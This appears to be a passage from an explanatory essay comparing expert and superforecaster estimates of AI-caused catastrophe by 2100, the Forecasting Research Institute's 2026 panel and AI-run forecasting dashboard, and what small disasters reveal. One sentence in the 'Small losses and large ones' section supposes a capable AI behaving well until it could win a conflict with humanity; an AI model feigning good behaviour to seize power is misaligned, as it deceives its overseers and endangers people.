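Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far we should trust a group about 2100 if it turns out to be right about 2030. The answer depends partly on how well skill at short-term forecasts carries over to 2100. An observer who trusts the two groups equally and averages their final medians of 20% and 0.12% would start at about 10%. If the short-term results favored the concerned group by two to one, that estimate would rise to 13.4% if the skill carried over fully, and to 11.7% if there were only a 50% chance that it did. The institute's 2025 finding is a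 reason to keep the adjustment small.

### Whether the estimates have moved

In 2022 and 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were as follows.

| | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 2.4% |

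The superforecasters hardly changed their estimates over four years in which AI progressed much faster than they had expected. The experts' median estimate fell by more than half, which shrank the gap between the two groups from almost sixfold to twofold.

Much of this apparently large convergence may come from a change in who answered. The tournament's experts included people who studied existential risk for a living, who may have been unusually worried. The questions may also differ in what counts as caused by AI. The institute's 2026 post describes the catastrophe as "AI-related" in one place and "directly caused by AI" in another, and Blake's answers in 2023 showed how much that distinction can matter.

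The experts' conditional forecasts are another reason to doubt that individual experts became less worried. The 2026 experts thought the catastrophe was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. If the 2022 experts thought the same way, the progress since then should have raised their estimates. Something else could have reassured them, such as a better response from governments, but a simpler explanation is that the 2026 group was made up of different experts.

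Other surveys don't show a fall. The median in the AI Impacts survey of researchers doubled between its last two rounds, although that survey also drew a new sample. To find out whether people have changed their minds, researchers need to ask the same people the same question again. The institute's panel follows its members over time, so later surveys could do this.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 gives us almost no evidence about who was right. If the risk were the same every year, someone who gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have put the chance of getting through the first four years at 99.3%, and someone who gave 2.13% would have put it at 99.9%.

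Narayanan and Kapoor would add that agreement between forecasters isn't evidence that they're accurate. In the new introduction to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and don't come from a validated method. They object only to the existential risk estimates. Narayanan advises the institute on its panel and considers it extremely valuable.

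### Small losses and large ones

One way to get more checkable answers is to forecast smaller disasters. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast the risk of catastrophe each week. Each model searches the web, chooses its own sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

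Harford says the outcomes range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. He reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

These figures broadly match the expert panel's forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But the models have access to the panel's forecasts online, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The models also share some of human forecasters' weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, and nobody has been able to test their forecasts over several decades.

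Harford sees the smaller losses as an advantage because we can observe them and might learn something from them about larger risks. They can certainly help us judge the forecasters. If the models repeatedly assigned a 10% chance to losses that happened half the time, we would have reason to distrust their other answers.

Estimating the probability of a large disaster from the number of small ones is much harder. Suppose AI causes one event a year that kills at least a thousand people. A catastrophe that kills 800 million is 800,000 times as large. If events become three times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, a catastrophe would happen about once in 650 years, but if they become ten times rarer, about once in 800,000 years. The forecasters would need to know how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises, and whether the pattern continues far beyond anything they have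 seen.

Skeptics and concerned people both have reasons to think the pattern wouldn't continue. A skeptic may expect governments to step in after the first few thousand deaths, which would make catastrophes rarer than the pattern suggests. A concerned person may expect a capable system to behave well until it could win a conflict with humanity. There might then be few small disasters before a very large one, so several quiet years wouldn't be reassuring.

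Financial losses are easier to observe, but they have many causes. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The institute's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Ordinary fraud or better reporting could also raise the figure, so a total near $31 billion would be weak evidence of rapid progress and even weaker evidence that AI might kill a tenth of humanity.

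Some small disasters also wouldn't help settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. The experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel both thought it more likely than not that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, both groups see a one in four chance that it will come by 2031.

The two sides disagree more about what would follow a first warning shot. In 2023, after about an hour's thought, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 5% for escalating warning shots by 2030, in which a second event ten times as large follows the first within three years. The skeptics' median was 0.25%. The first event might surprise nobody, but the second would suggest that people had failed to respond in time. If this escalation happened, the skeptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe would be 1.3%, compared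 with 0.1% if it didn't.
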